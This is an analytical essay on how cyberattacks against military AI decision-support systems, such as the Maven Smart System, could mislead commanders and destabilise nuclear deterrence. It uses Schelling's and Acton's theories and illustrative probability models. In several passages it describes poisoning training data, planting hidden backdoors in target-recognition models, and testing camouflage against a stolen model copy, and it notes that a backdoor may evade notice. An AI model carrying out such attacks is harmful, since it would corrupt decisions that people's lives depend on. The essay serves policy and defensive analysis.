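# Cyber Attacks on Military AI and the Stability of Deterrence

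## Military decision-support AI and the stability of deterrence

An AI decision-support system is software that uses machine learning to turn data into assessments, forecasts or recommendations for a human decision-maker. Armed forces use such systems to sort intelligence, nominate targets and compare courses of action. The systems do not fire weapons themselves but leave the decision to a person, which is partly why they have been regulated less than autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, does not cover decision support, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

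Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing the would-be attacker that it would lose more than it gained. Among nuclear-armed states, it depends heavily on information. Each government needs to know whether an attack is under way and whether its own forces could still retaliate, and it has to guess what the other side believes about both. Software that shapes those beliefs becomes worth attacking, and it can also fail without being attacked. In either case, false or missing information could lead one side to take a step that the other interprets as the start of a war.

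In a June 2025 paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer sort military decision-support systems by function. Descriptive systems organise data into a picture of the situation, predictive systems estimate what will happen next, and prescriptive systems recommend what to do. They expect prediction to work well where physics governs the outcome, as with the impact point of a ballistic missile, but badly where the software has to infer intentions from behaviour, and deterrence depends largely on intentions.

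### From sensor to commander

In a hypothetical case, a drone photographs six covered trucks at the edge of a forest where an opponent keeps mobile missile launchers. The same afternoon, a villager posts a video of heavy vehicles on a nearby road. There are seven stages between the trucks and a commander's decision. Along the way, an attacker can compromise integrity (by corrupting data or software), availability (by blocking access to them) or confidentiality (by reading them).

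The first step is collecting data. The Maven Smart System, the US military's main platform of this kind, takes in more than 150 sources, including satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, according to demonstrations by its developer, Palantir, described in the Tom's Hardware article *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. An opponent can park decoys in the forest, imitate a radio signal, stage the villager's video, or jam the drone's link so that no picture arrives. None of this requires breaking into the system, and public sources are the easiest to corrupt because anyone can add to them.

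Most labelling happens before a crisis. Software recognises a launcher only because people have already marked launchers in other images, and Maven's image models learned from millions of such examples. Planting false labels or doctored images in this training data is a form of data poisoning. If new labels stop arriving, the model keeps working at first but becomes less accurate as the opponent repaints or replaces its vehicles.

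The photograph then goes into storage, with a time, a place and a source attached. Someone with permission to write to the database could change the trucks' recorded position by fifty kilometres or delete them from the record, and someone who only steals the data would still learn what its owner has seen. Storage can extend well beyond military servers. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot portal, checks answers against saved Google search results, and BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that some service members fear this practice could corrupt its data.

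Fusion combines the photograph with a radar track, an intercepted message and the villager's video because all four are judged to concern the same trucks. Errors multiply easily at this step, since one false report that arrives by two routes can look like two independent confirmations. If a feed is missing, the picture may still look complete unless the display marks the gap.

Next a model classifies the trucks as probable launchers and attaches a confidence score. An attacker might have planted a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a chosen trigger appears, or might alter the trucks' appearance so that a sound model misjudges them. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that researchers have observed such failures in experiments; they could plausibly occur in military operations too. A model can also become unavailable for reasons unrelated to any enemy. Maven uses Anthropic's model Claude,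 and the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early 2026 during a dispute over the model's safeguards, according to a Reuters report carried in Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026).

In an example from Rosen and Anderson-Samways, the analyst sees a ranked list in which each entry has a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of civilian harm. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for options that use only aircraft already nearby, and the system offers a munition with a larger blast radius and a revised estimate. The weak point at this stage is the analyst's attention, because automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, grows as time shortens. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the agency that oversaw Maven, said that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour,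 and one Army corps reportedly matched the output of a 2,000-person targeting cell with about 20 people. Those are separate claims, but if 20 people had to check 1,000 recommendations in an hour, each would have 72 seconds per item.

The commander may receive only a one-sentence report that launchers are dispersing and the strike window is closing, without the villager's video, the confidence score or the doubtful label behind it. Cutting communications at this last stage forces the staff back to telephones and paper. An attacker who forges a message can undo careful work at every earlier stage.

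### What is in service

Project Maven began in 2017 as an effort to label drone footage and has since become a general command platform. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said at a September conference that Maven had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 after the start of Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told the same conference that Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) cites other officials' figures of more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours and about 6 million pages of text processed daily.

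These official claims come from people with an interest in the programme. They include the number of strikes and users, but not the share of targets the software identified correctly or how often analysts rejected its suggestions, which would help show how often it errs. Palantir maintains that its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans select and approve targets.

Policy is deepening the military's dependence on Maven. On 9 March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a programme of record by the end of September, a status that brings stable long-term funding. Since 1 October every Marine Corps command has been allowed to use it on any suitable network; previously only certain commands could, and only on the military's secret-level network. The Marines have also replaced their manual procedure for situation reports with a Maven application. Stanley says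 that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*), and he wants a "golden thread" from sensor data to decision (ExecutiveGov, *Cameron Stanley*). Linking everything in one system saves time, but it removes separate places where a discrepancy might have shown up, and every new account is another that an intruder could steal.

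GenAI.mil has a broader group of users, who mostly use it for more clerical work. The department opened it on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini (Department of War, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform*, 2025). (The Department of Defense has used "Department of War" as a second title since September 2025.) Lopez, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, describes the later additions and notes that Gemini is cleared for controlled unclassified information. By July 2026 the portal had 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 custom AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence (Edwards, *Cameron Stanley*, 2026). In September an official said it had more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, 2026). Much of the early use that BGR describes was for memos and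 slides, but staff papers feed into assessments, and Stanley plans to extend the portal to higher classification levels.

The AI strategy behind both systems, which the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, aims to accelerate "America's Military AI Dominance". Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to become an "AI-first" force. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) lists seven "Pace-Setting Projects" and aggressive mandates for access to data. Courtney, in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, adds a requirement for "30-day AI Model Parity", apparently a cap on how far military versions may lag behind commercial ones. Project leaders report progress to the department's leadership every month, and the first demonstrations are due in July 2026, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). Open data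 and monthly deadlines speed up development but leave less time to inspect what enters the pipeline.

Less is publicly known about other countries' systems. In *The Data Is the Target*, Sam Bresnick and Emelia Probasco (2026) write that Russia, China and Israel are adopting sophisticated decision-support systems. They rely on press reports from Forbes about a Russian system for front-line decisions, the South China Morning Post about a Chinese system that plans and coordinates mass air strikes, and +972 Magazine about Lavender, a system the Israeli army uses in Gaza. The report on the Chinese system describes its unveiling, which does not prove that military units use it. In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, Mishra and Reiner (2025) write that another Israeli army system, Gospel, processes battlefield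 data to make tactical recommendations. Bresnick and Probasco also mention reports that Iran used commercial AI models to find and target US bases, which suggests that a state can acquire some of Maven's functions without building a similar system.

### Deterrence, stability and escalation

A state can deter by denial, making an attack unlikely to succeed, or by punishment, threatening to retaliate. Nuclear deterrence relies mainly on punishment, so it requires second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. States protect this capability by hiding missiles in submarines, moving them on trucks or burying them in hardened silos. Counterforce attacks, which target an opponent's nuclear forces and their command rather than its cities, threaten it.

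Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first or fears that the other will. Governments' confidence that they could retaliate after an attack supports it, because they then have no need to fire first. A government that expects to lose its missiles in the first hour is under pressure to use them early, and a rival that recognizes this has a reason to strike early too.

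Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, comprises the sensors, networks and procedures by which nuclear forces are warned, directed and restrained. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, gives the five functions that the US government assigns to it:

- detecting an attack, warning of it and establishing its character
- adapting nuclear plans
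- bringing the president and advisers into conference
- receiving and carrying out presidential orders
- managing and directing the forces

Nuclear weapons must always work when the president orders their use and must never work otherwise. Lost data mainly threaten the first requirement, since a force that is blinded or disconnected may fail to carry out an order. A false warning of an attack may prompt the president to order a real strike, so false data mainly threaten the second.

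Whether nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems already use AI depends on what counts as AI. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who led Project Maven, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that he sees no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into these systems. Mishra and Reiner include older and narrower software, and by that definition NC3 has used AI for decades. Early-warning systems use rule-based programs to recognise a launch, which human operators then validate. Pathfinder, a tool at the US-Canadian air defence command, merges data from more than 300 sensors. US Strategic Command told the Senate in March 2025 that it sees opportunities to bring machine learning into the nuclear architecture, and promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a decision on nuclear use. Shanahan's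 statement therefore holds best for modern, opaque models, and may not hold for long.

Writers on escalation distinguish three kinds. Deliberate escalation is intended, as when a government that is losing a conventional war fires one nuclear weapon to force a halt. Inadvertent escalation occurs when one side acts deliberately but does not expect the other to see the act as crossing a threshold. For example, an air force might bomb a radar to clear a path for its planes, unaware that the radar is also used to detect nuclear missiles. Accidental escalation results from a malfunction, an error or an unauthorised act, such as a missile crew firing without orders.

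Corrupted decision support is hard to classify under this scheme. Suppose a president orders a pre-emptive strike because a poisoned assessment falsely shows enemy launchers preparing to fire. The president's act is deliberate but mistaken, and the hackers may have meant only to confuse a supply depot. The classification and the remedy therefore depend on whether one examines the president's act or the hackers'. Locks and codes on warheads stop a crew from firing without orders, but they do not stop a leader from giving a lawful order based on a false assessment.

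### How conventional AI reaches nuclear decisions

Chernavskikh and Palayer limit their study to military AI outside nuclear command and nuclear delivery vehicles, and they find two ways it can lead to nuclear risk.

Decision-support software is one way that military AI could destabilise deterrence. Users of opaque software get no reasons they could test, and even the wording or layout of its output can push them towards an alarming conclusion. Faster operations leave less time to question that conclusion. According to the paper, humans stay in the process but gradually lose the conditions they need to exercise judgement. The danger is greater where forces can launch within minutes of a warning, as in Russia and the United States, than where warheads are normally kept apart from their launchers, as the paper reports of China and India. The paper suggests that the danger is also greater where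 one leader decides alone than where several people must agree.

AI can also destabilize deterrence through counterforce, by helping conventional forces search for mobile launchers and submarines and guide weapons to them. This makes a rival doubt that its second-strike forces would survive. The belief alone may be destabilizing, because a government that thinks its launchers can be found has reason to disperse them or ready them early, whether or not the software works. Chernavskikh and Palayer, however, expect large, diverse arsenals to remain fairly secure in the near term, because destroying hardened and scattered targets still takes a great many weapons. They see more danger for smaller arsenals, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea.

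Both routes are shorter where conventional and nuclear forces share satellites, bases or missiles. The paper cites Ukraine's use of AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and early-warning radar, and Russia's 2024 doctrine, which counts drones among the aerospace attacks that might justify nuclear use. AI-enabled conventional weapons have already struck parts of a nuclear force. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, and any theory of automatic escalation has to account for that. The paper is conceptual. It identifies pathways without estimating their probability, and it describes the subject as underexplored.

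In Shanahan's account of how the first route might work inside a bureaucracy, errors in an ordinary intelligence tool pass into other systems, and officials weighing nuclear options may not know that AI shaped what they are reading. The error about the six trucks could spread this way, from a targeting list into a daily summary and then into an estimate of whether the opponent is dispersing its missiles. Such a spread is plausible but has so far not been documented in any real crisis. Shanahan wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

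### The five links

For an attack on decision-support AI to end in escalation, five things have to happen in turn:

1. Access: an adversary reaches the system, its suppliers or the sources it reads.
2. Corruption or loss: data or models become false, or become unavailable when someone needs them.
3. Failure to notice: operators neither catch the fault nor discount the output.
4. A changed decision: a commander does something that a true picture would have ruled out.
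5. A rival's reaction: the other side sees the result and responds in a way that raises the stakes.

The probability of the whole sequence is the product of five conditional probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier links have held:

P = P(access) × P(corruption, given access) × P(unnoticed, given corruption) × P(changed decision, given that nobody noticed) × P(dangerous reaction, given that decision)

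If each of the five links held half the time, one attempt in 32, or about 3 per cent, would run to the end. If each held nine times in ten, 59 per cent would. Nobody has measured these values, and the two results are too far apart to justify confidence in either a high or a low estimate. Even at one chance in 32 per attempt, twenty independent attempts would have a 47 per cent chance of at least one success.

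Each kind of evidence tests only some of the links. Audits and field tests examine whether attackers can gain access. Laboratory experiments usually assume access and measure the corruption, and sometimes whether anyone detects it. War games place players in a crisis, often with doubtful information, to study what they decide and how opponents respond, but the players know that nobody will die. Recorded incidents involve several links together under real conditions, but they are few, and many predate modern AI. Theory focuses on the last two links and explains why a reaction might follow, but not how often it would.

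The sequence can also start at its second link, when a system fails without being attacked. In that case there is no adversary to find or deter. An intrusion that the victim discovers may also provoke a reaction even if the intruder altered nothing, because the victim cannot be sure that nothing was altered.

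## Theory: how false or missing information changes the incentive to strike first

Deterrence theorists were studying how fear changes a decision, and how a rival reacts to it, decades before anyone could poison an AI model. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether two governments that both prefer peace could still frighten each other into war, and whether such a war could result from careful calculation or only from panic.

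### Reciprocal fear

*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) illustrates the reciprocal fear of surprise attack with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave. But each may think the other is about to shoot, and may suspect that the other thinks the same of him, so both have a reason to fire first.

Schelling used a simple game to test the intuition that such fears build on each other. Each side scores 1 if nobody attacks, 0.5 if it surprises the other, minus 0.5 if the other surprises it, and 0 if both attack at once, so peace is best for both. He then gave each side a known chance of attacking even when it should not, because it is irrational, secretly prefers war or launches by mistake. If that chance is 20 per cent on both sides, each side expects 0.64 from waiting and 0.40 from attacking, so both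 wait. If one side's chance rises to 80 per cent, the other expects minus 0.14 from waiting and 0.10 from attacking. It therefore attacks, and its rival foresees this and attacks too. War is certain in this game once either side's chance exceeds 50 per cent, but until then fear of the other side's fear adds nothing to the risk.

A frightened householder who confronts a burglar is more likely to shoot, which frightens the burglar, and each one's fear then adds to the other's and increases the danger. Schelling found that warning systems can cause the same escalation between rational governments. Every warning system sometimes misses real attacks and sometimes reports attacks that are not happening, and for a given budget, reducing one error increases the other. A government that becomes more afraid of a surprise attack will sensibly accept more false alarms so that it misses fewer real attacks.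 That makes it more likely to attack by mistake, which gives its rival a reason to accept more false alarms too.

AI decision support involves the same trade-off. Someone must set the confidence score at which the software reports six covered trucks as missile launchers, and someone may lower that threshold in a crisis. Schelling doubted that governments could easily agree to limit such settings, because the settings are largely rules for future decisions, which the other side cannot inspect.

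### A threshold for striking first

The argument can be reduced to one choice. A government believes with probability p that an attack is coming, and it can strike first or wait. B is the gain from pre-empting an attack that really is coming, meaning the losses the government avoids by going first. C is the cost of a needless strike. Striking first pays when

p × B > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (C + B)

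Schelling expresses the same test as odds, dividing the loss from wrongly attacking by the loss from wrongly failing to attack. Both losses are 0.5 in his game, so the threshold is 50 per cent.

Suppose C is 180, in arbitrary units. If B is 20, the government should strike only when it is more than 90 per cent sure that an attack is coming. If B is 220, the threshold falls to 45 per cent, because the government would lose more by going second, even if the rival is equally hostile in both cases. B is small for a state whose submarines could retaliate whatever happened, and large for one with only a few missiles that its opponent can find. Schelling pointed out that secure forces also reduce the need to react quickly to an alarm that may be false.

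False data mainly affect p, while vulnerable forces and networks raise B. An attack on decision-support software can both change p and raise B, and these effects sometimes work in opposite directions.

### How much an alarm should change a belief

The following figures are illustrative and do not describe any real system. Suppose that on a given day the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000. The warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of days without one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, gives

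P(attack, given an alarm) = (0.001 × 0.99) / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.50

In a million such days, there would be 1,000 attacks, and the system would detect 990 of them. It would also raise 999 false alarms on the days without an attack. Only about half of all alarms would be correct because attacks are so rare, even though the system looks almost perfect.

Suppose that tampering raises the false-alarm rate to 1 per cent. The system then produces 9,990 false alarms alongside the same 990 correct ones, and the chance that an alarm is correct drops to about 9 per cent. If tampering instead cuts the detection rate to 50 per cent, the system misses 500 attacks rather than 10, and the chance of an attack on a day without an alarm is about 50 times higher.

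| State of the system | Signal | Chance of attack, as an unaware user sees it | Chance of attack, as an informed user sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Alarm | 50% | 50% |
| False alarms raised to 1% | Alarm | 50% | 9% |
| Sound | Silence | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Detection cut to 50% | Silence | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

A government with a B of 220 strikes when the chance that an alarm is genuine exceeds 45 per cent. An alarm from a sound system has a 50 per cent chance of being genuine, which is just enough to justify a strike. If an intruder has raised the false-alarm rate undetected, the true chance falls to 9 per cent, but the government still assumes 50 per cent and strikes. By its own valuation, that strike has an expected loss of about 144 units. Officers who knew about the tampering would wait, since B would have to exceed about 1,800 to justify a strike at 9 per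 cent.

If B is only 20, even the deceived government waits, because 50 per cent is far below 90. Secure forces therefore give some protection against undetected data corruption.

A tenfold rise in false alarms would probably be noticed soon. In this example, false alarms would occur roughly every three months instead of every three years, and somebody would investigate. A backdoor could be harder to notice because it would cause no errors in routine operation.

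Knowing about the tampering also helps less in a crisis. If the chance of attack is already 1 in 20 before any alarm, an alarm from an untampered system raises it to 98 per cent. If tampering has raised the false-alarm rate to 1 per cent and everyone knows it, an alarm still raises the chance of attack to 84 per cent, which is below the 90 per cent threshold but well above the 45 per cent one. Officers who would rightly dismiss a compromised system's alarm in peacetime might therefore have good reason to take it seriously in a crisis.

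### Lies, blackouts and distrust

False data from a system changes what its users believe without giving them a reason to check. Schneider (2026) argues in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* that cyberattacks exploiting trust in data carry the greatest risk of escalation. A podcast on her work, Texas National Security Review's *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (2026), includes her warning that data manipulation becomes a greater risk as surveillance networks become more entangled with AI. A false alarm pushes its victim towards a strike, but false reassurance keeps the victim from acting. That inaction is disastrous if an attack is coming and, for this one decision, harmless if it is not.

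Missing data do little by themselves to justify a strike. Even with detection cut in half, the absence of a warning leaves only a 1 in 2,000 risk of attack, far below either threshold. But a blackout may also be evidence of an attack, because an enemy planning one has reason to blind its victim first. Suppose, again for illustration, that half of all attacks begin with a blackout and that blackouts happen on 1 per cent of other days. If the chance of attack was 1 in 1,000, a blackout raises it to about 5 per cent. If it was 1 in 20, a blackout raises it to 72 per cent, so an accidental outage that would be treated as a maintenance problem in calm times could lead to war in a crisis.

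A blackout can also raise B, since a government that cannot see what is happening or reach its own forces expects to lose more by waiting. Meanwhile, the software may keep giving advice based on old data. Some players worried about this in the crisis games described in *Algorithmic Stability*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), fearing that cutting a rival's communications would make its bad algorithms worse.

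Distrust of the system can change the decision to strike even when the system is sound. Suppose its users wrongly think there is an even chance that someone has raised its false-alarm rate to 1 per cent. They should then read an alarm as about a 15 per cent chance of attack instead of 50. Their suspicion alone would keep a government with a 45 per cent threshold from striking.

But the same suspicion might spread to the networks that connect the government to its missiles, which would raise B as well. B would have to reach about 1,000 to lower the threshold to 15 per cent. Schneider describes this fear as one of the main arguments for expecting pre-emption. In this argument, a state becomes so alarmed by weaknesses in its nuclear command that it no longer trusts its ability to retaliate, or its picture of events, and strikes while it still can. She suggests that it would take little to push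 North Korea into doing so. Under its 2022 nuclear law, North Korea threatens pre-emptive use if its leaders judge that a fatal attack on important strategic targets is on the horizon.

A government that finds an intruder in its systems could therefore doubt its warnings, which would give it a reason to wait, and doubt its ability to retaliate, which would give it a reason to strike first. Theory cannot establish which doubt would have the stronger effect, and researchers have begun to test the question in war games.

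### The capability/vulnerability paradox

So far B has depended on whether nuclear forces would survive an attack. Jacquelyn Schneider's *Digitally-Enabled Warfare* (Center for a New American Security, 2016) applies similar reasoning to digital networks. Under its capability/vulnerability paradox, the more an armed force gains from its networks, the more an opponent gains by disabling them first.

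Her main example is the radar that guides an anti-aircraft missile. The old analogue version is hard to read, needs well-trained operators and can take only a few instructions from headquarters. A digital upgrade accepts target data from other sensors, tracks more targets and resists jamming. For one Soviet-designed missile, the advertised chance of hitting an aircraft rose from 0.5 to between 0.72 and 0.99. But the upgraded radar has software, purchased hardware and a network connection, all of which an enemy can attack. Crews who have used only the digital display may be unable to spot a deception and override it.

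The paradox gives both sides a reason to move early. A weaker state may believe it has no chance unless it cripples its opponent's network at the start. The stronger state knows it cannot fight well without its network, so it has a reason to destroy the weapons that threaten the network before they are used. Schneider compares this reliance on networks to reliance on oil. Engines made navies far more powerful but dependent on fuel, and the American oil embargo weighed heavily in Japan's decision to attack Pearl Harbor in 1941.

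She distinguishes forces that use digital systems from forces that cannot operate without them. A digitally enabled air defence unit takes targets from the network but can still find its own if the connection fails, whereas a dependent one cannot. She considers medium capability and low vulnerability the most stable combination. Maven's displacement of older systems and manual procedures looks like a step towards dependence, but it does not show how well units could work without Maven, which matters more for stability than the number of users.

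Schneider made the claim more precise in a 2019 article in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, arguing that dependence creates potential "pockets of dangerous instability" when adversaries can also exploit the vulnerability. In her 2026 paper, she argues that the shape of the network matters too. Highly centralised nodes make a network efficient but concentrate its value in a few places, which she says can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation. According to the podcast, she uses percolation theory, the mathematics of how networks hold together or break apart as connections fail, to explain where nuclear networks are weak.

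Much of the paradox concerns attacks with cyber or conventional weapons, which have their own values of C. C is far lower for a needless cyberattack on a data centre than for a needless nuclear strike. If B is 20, reducing C from 180 to 20 lowers the threshold from 90 to 50 per cent. The most tempting early moves are therefore likely to be the less destructive ones, which would lead to nuclear use only if the victim reacted dangerously.

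The 2016 paper also assumes that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace, which it calls the consensus at the time. It describes combining high capability with low vulnerability as impossible with the technology of the time. If defenders can restore a damaged network within hours, an attacker gains less by striking it first, and the paradox weakens.

### Reasons to expect restraint

Schneider divides the research on cyber operations and nuclear stability into two camps. Scholars who start from nuclear theory mostly expect cyber operations to make nuclear use more likely. Those who study actual cyber operations find little evidence of escalation. They note that cyberattacks give governments more room to bargain and tend not to provoke strong emotional reactions, and that civilian and military networks depend on each other. Schneider argues that far too much of the literature rests on unfounded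 hypotheses about what hackers can do and how leaders would respond. The evidence of restraint comes from operations that did not threaten a state's ability to retaliate during a nuclear crisis, so it may not apply to operations that do.

Corrupted data might even protect deterrence. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Introduction: Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, suggest that a defender could spoof an attacker's surveillance or poison the data used to train its software. The attacker would then doubt that it could find all of the defender's mobile missiles. If it thinks its strike has only an even chance of working, and a failed strike gains it nothing, its B falls from 220 to 110 and its threshold rises from 45 to 62 per cent. In Schelling's simpler version, the burglar may have wet ammunition, and if both men know this, the householder has less reason to shoot first.

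Poisoned data can discourage a first strike only if the attacker suspects the poisoning. An attacker that has not discovered it will still trust its targeting software, and may launch a strike that fails to disarm its opponent. Announcing the poisoning gives the attacker a chance to repair the data. A general suspicion that such data are unreliable might be enough, but a defender cannot count on creating the right amount of suspicion.

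The more common argument for AI is that it could improve warning. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, argue that automation, if used well, could make nuclear operations more reliable, reduce accidents and give leaders more time. They could name only a few earlier studies, including one by Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn for RAND. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, revisit their 2024 argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command offers opportunities as well as risks. They report progress in using AI for the cybersecurity of nuclear command, which might make tampering harder, but say nuclear uses are a lower priority at the Pentagon.

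Time is valuable because it lets officers check an alarm against a second system. Suppose the first alarm has raised the chance of attack to 50 per cent, and the second system is equally accurate and uses separate sensors. If the second system shows nothing, the chance falls to about 1 per cent. But if both systems draw on the same corrupted feed, checking the second makes officers more confident without giving them any new information.

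Better accuracy makes a false alarm planted by an intruder more dangerous, because the system's users have more reason to believe it. If AI reduced false alarms in the earlier example from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent, the reduction would be a large gain in safety, but each alarm would now mean a 91 per cent chance of attack, enough to cross even the 90 per cent threshold. Schelling also warned that some improvements in warning technology are perverse, because they lead their owners to choose settings that produce more false alarms than before.

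Automation is often brittle in unfamiliar situations, and Horowitz and colleagues expect the states most willing to accept this to be the ones that fear for their ability to retaliate. In the threshold model, those states have the largest B and so need the least evidence to strike, which means the automation's mistakes would be more likely to lead them to strike first than other states.

The CSIS study argues more broadly that algorithms that reduce uncertainty should support deterrence, because governments find restraint harder when they know little about each other's strength and resolve. It also argues that a model trained on past events would be slow to predict war, because wars are rare and most military movements have ordinary explanations. In Bayesian terms, the model would start from a low prior. This should help it avoid overreacting to an extra surveillance flight, but would also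 make it slow to detect a real attack. The prior also depends on the training data. Trinkunas and Lin point out that real nuclear crises provide very few examples, so developers may have to add synthetic ones from simulations and war games. Games designed to study escalation contain far more of it than history does, so training on them could raise the prior.

CSIS tested part of its argument in a game with 29 experienced national security professionals. Players who knew the extent of a rival's AI and players who did not gave statistically similar estimates of nuclear risk, although the uninformed group chose stronger conventional responses late in the game. CSIS acknowledges that the sample was small. The experiment also varied only what players knew about the rival's AI and did not test what happens when their own software is wrong. It therefore provides some evidence that AI is not inherently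 escalatory, but weaker evidence that corrupted AI would be safe.

Distrust does not reliably produce caution either. Trinkunas and Lin describe users of new technology as swinging between irrational scepticism and overconfidence. An intrusion that sceptical officers would have caught could succeed a few years later, after the system has performed well and people have stopped checking it.

### What the threshold leaves out

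The model does not explain why anyone would want a war. Much of the probability p comes from politics, such as a dispute over territory, a promise to an ally or a leader's fear of losing power, and a warning system only adjusts it. A government that is losing a conventional war may escalate deliberately without fearing an incoming strike, so better warning data would have little effect on that decision.

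C is probably far too low for a nuclear strike against an opponent that can retaliate. If it were 1,800 instead of 180, a government with a B of 220 would need to be 89 per cent sure before striking. A leader who regards nuclear war as the worst possible outcome might not strike however strong the warning, and would rather absorb a first blow than start a war by mistake. Horowitz and colleagues observe that accidents between nuclear powers have raised tensions without leading to escalation, and this dread may be one reason. They also cite a 1995 article by Dan Reiter whose title states that pre-emptive wars "almost never happen". C is much lower for lesser steps such as dispersing missiles or bombing an airfield, so false data could still prompt them, and a rival might misread them.

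Besides striking or waiting, real governments can telephone the other side, put bombers in the air, send another drone or ask a human source. Most of these steps either bring in new information or reduce the losses from waiting. The formula also treats a government as a single calm, rational decision-maker. Trinkunas and Lin stress that people depart from rational choice in large and systematic ways, especially under time pressure, when they fall back on mental shortcuts. Schelling himself observed that a hurried decision may depend on who is in the room. He added that a group whose members have different thresholds can behave like the nervous householder, with the chance of a vote to attack rising steadily as the danger grows.

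Finally, the model has only two players. Schelling mentions work by Arthur Lee Burns on how a mischievous third party might provoke a war between two others through an act whose author is uncertain. Altering data could be such an act. A government that discovers altered data during a crisis is likely to suspect the rival it is already watching, and so to raise its estimate of p, even if someone else was responsible.

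## Theory: how hidden intrusions are misread

A government in a crisis may find an intruder before it finds any altered data. Suppose technicians discover malware on the server that stores images for target-recognition software, but the images look untouched. The government has to guess whether the intruder is a spy who wants to know which images the software has been given or a saboteur waiting for an order.

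### Why spying looks like sabotage

Cyber espionage copies data from a system without otherwise harming it, while a cyberattack stops the system from working properly. James Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, argues that this distinction is much less clear in networks than in physical space. Both begin by entering a system and staying hidden. Analysts need time to work out what malware can do, and leaders may have to decide how to respond before the analysis is finished. Even if analysts prove that the malware can only copy files, the weakness that let it in could let in more harmful malware until they find and fix it.

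Spying can also turn into sabotage. Lindsay (2019) notes in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* that Stuxnet, the virus with which the United States and Israel reportedly wrecked Iranian centrifuges, began as reconnaissance. Armed forces break into networks in peacetime to prepare attacks they may never carry out, a practice known as operational preparation of the environment. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) examines how Chinese and American leaders and cyber forces approach such operations, and concludes that the risk of inadvertent escalation in a future crisis between the two countries "cannot be dismissed", though this does not indicate how likely escalation is.

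The intruder's motives may be defensive. Nuclear-armed states want to watch each other's forces for signs of an attack, and an intruder may be checking that a rival's deterrent works, which Lindsay thinks would usually help stability. The effect changes if the intruder is discovered, because a government that rarely learns whether its camouflage has fooled a satellite now knows that its defences have failed. It may then fear that the stolen data include the locations of its mobile missiles. Acton expects China and Russia to worry that the United States is preparing to stop them from launching. American officials, who are more confident that their forces would survive, might instead suspect that Russia or China was preparing to use nuclear weapons.

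Stolen data can be enough to attack an AI decision-support system. An intruder who copies a recognition model can test camouflage on the copy until something fools it. The victim's own model never changes, so proof that the intruder only read files would not be very reassuring.

### Acton's argument from entanglement

Nuclear and conventional forces are entangled when they share sensors, networks or bases, so that an attack on one can harm the other. The Carnegie Endowment volume *Entanglement* (2017) uses the term more broadly, to include missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, and non-nuclear threats to nuclear forces. Acton's *For Better or for Worse* (2019) gives four reasons why the danger is growing between the United States and its two main rivals.

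Suppose a country runs one AI system that merges satellite images, radar tracks and intercepted messages. Its air force uses the merged picture to find enemy aircraft, and its nuclear command uses the same picture to judge whether missiles are incoming. Acton's premises apply to this system as follows.

1. Non-nuclear weapons increasingly threaten command and intelligence systems. An enemy could corrupt the AI system's data, jam its feeds or bomb its data centre.
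2. Nuclear command relies more and more on equipment that also serves conventional forces. Here it relies on the air force's picture.
3. Cost-cutting since the Cold War has removed backups. If the AI system fails, nuclear commanders have less to check it against. Acton makes this claim only about the United States, because too little is public about Russia and China.
4. China, Russia and the United States are developing plans for conventional war that include attacks on such systems. The enemy wants this one disabled so that its aircraft can get through.

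An enemy fighting a purely conventional war could therefore damage the country's nuclear command without meaning to. Acton calls this an incidental attack. The victim sees its nuclear warning systems fail during the war and has to decide why.

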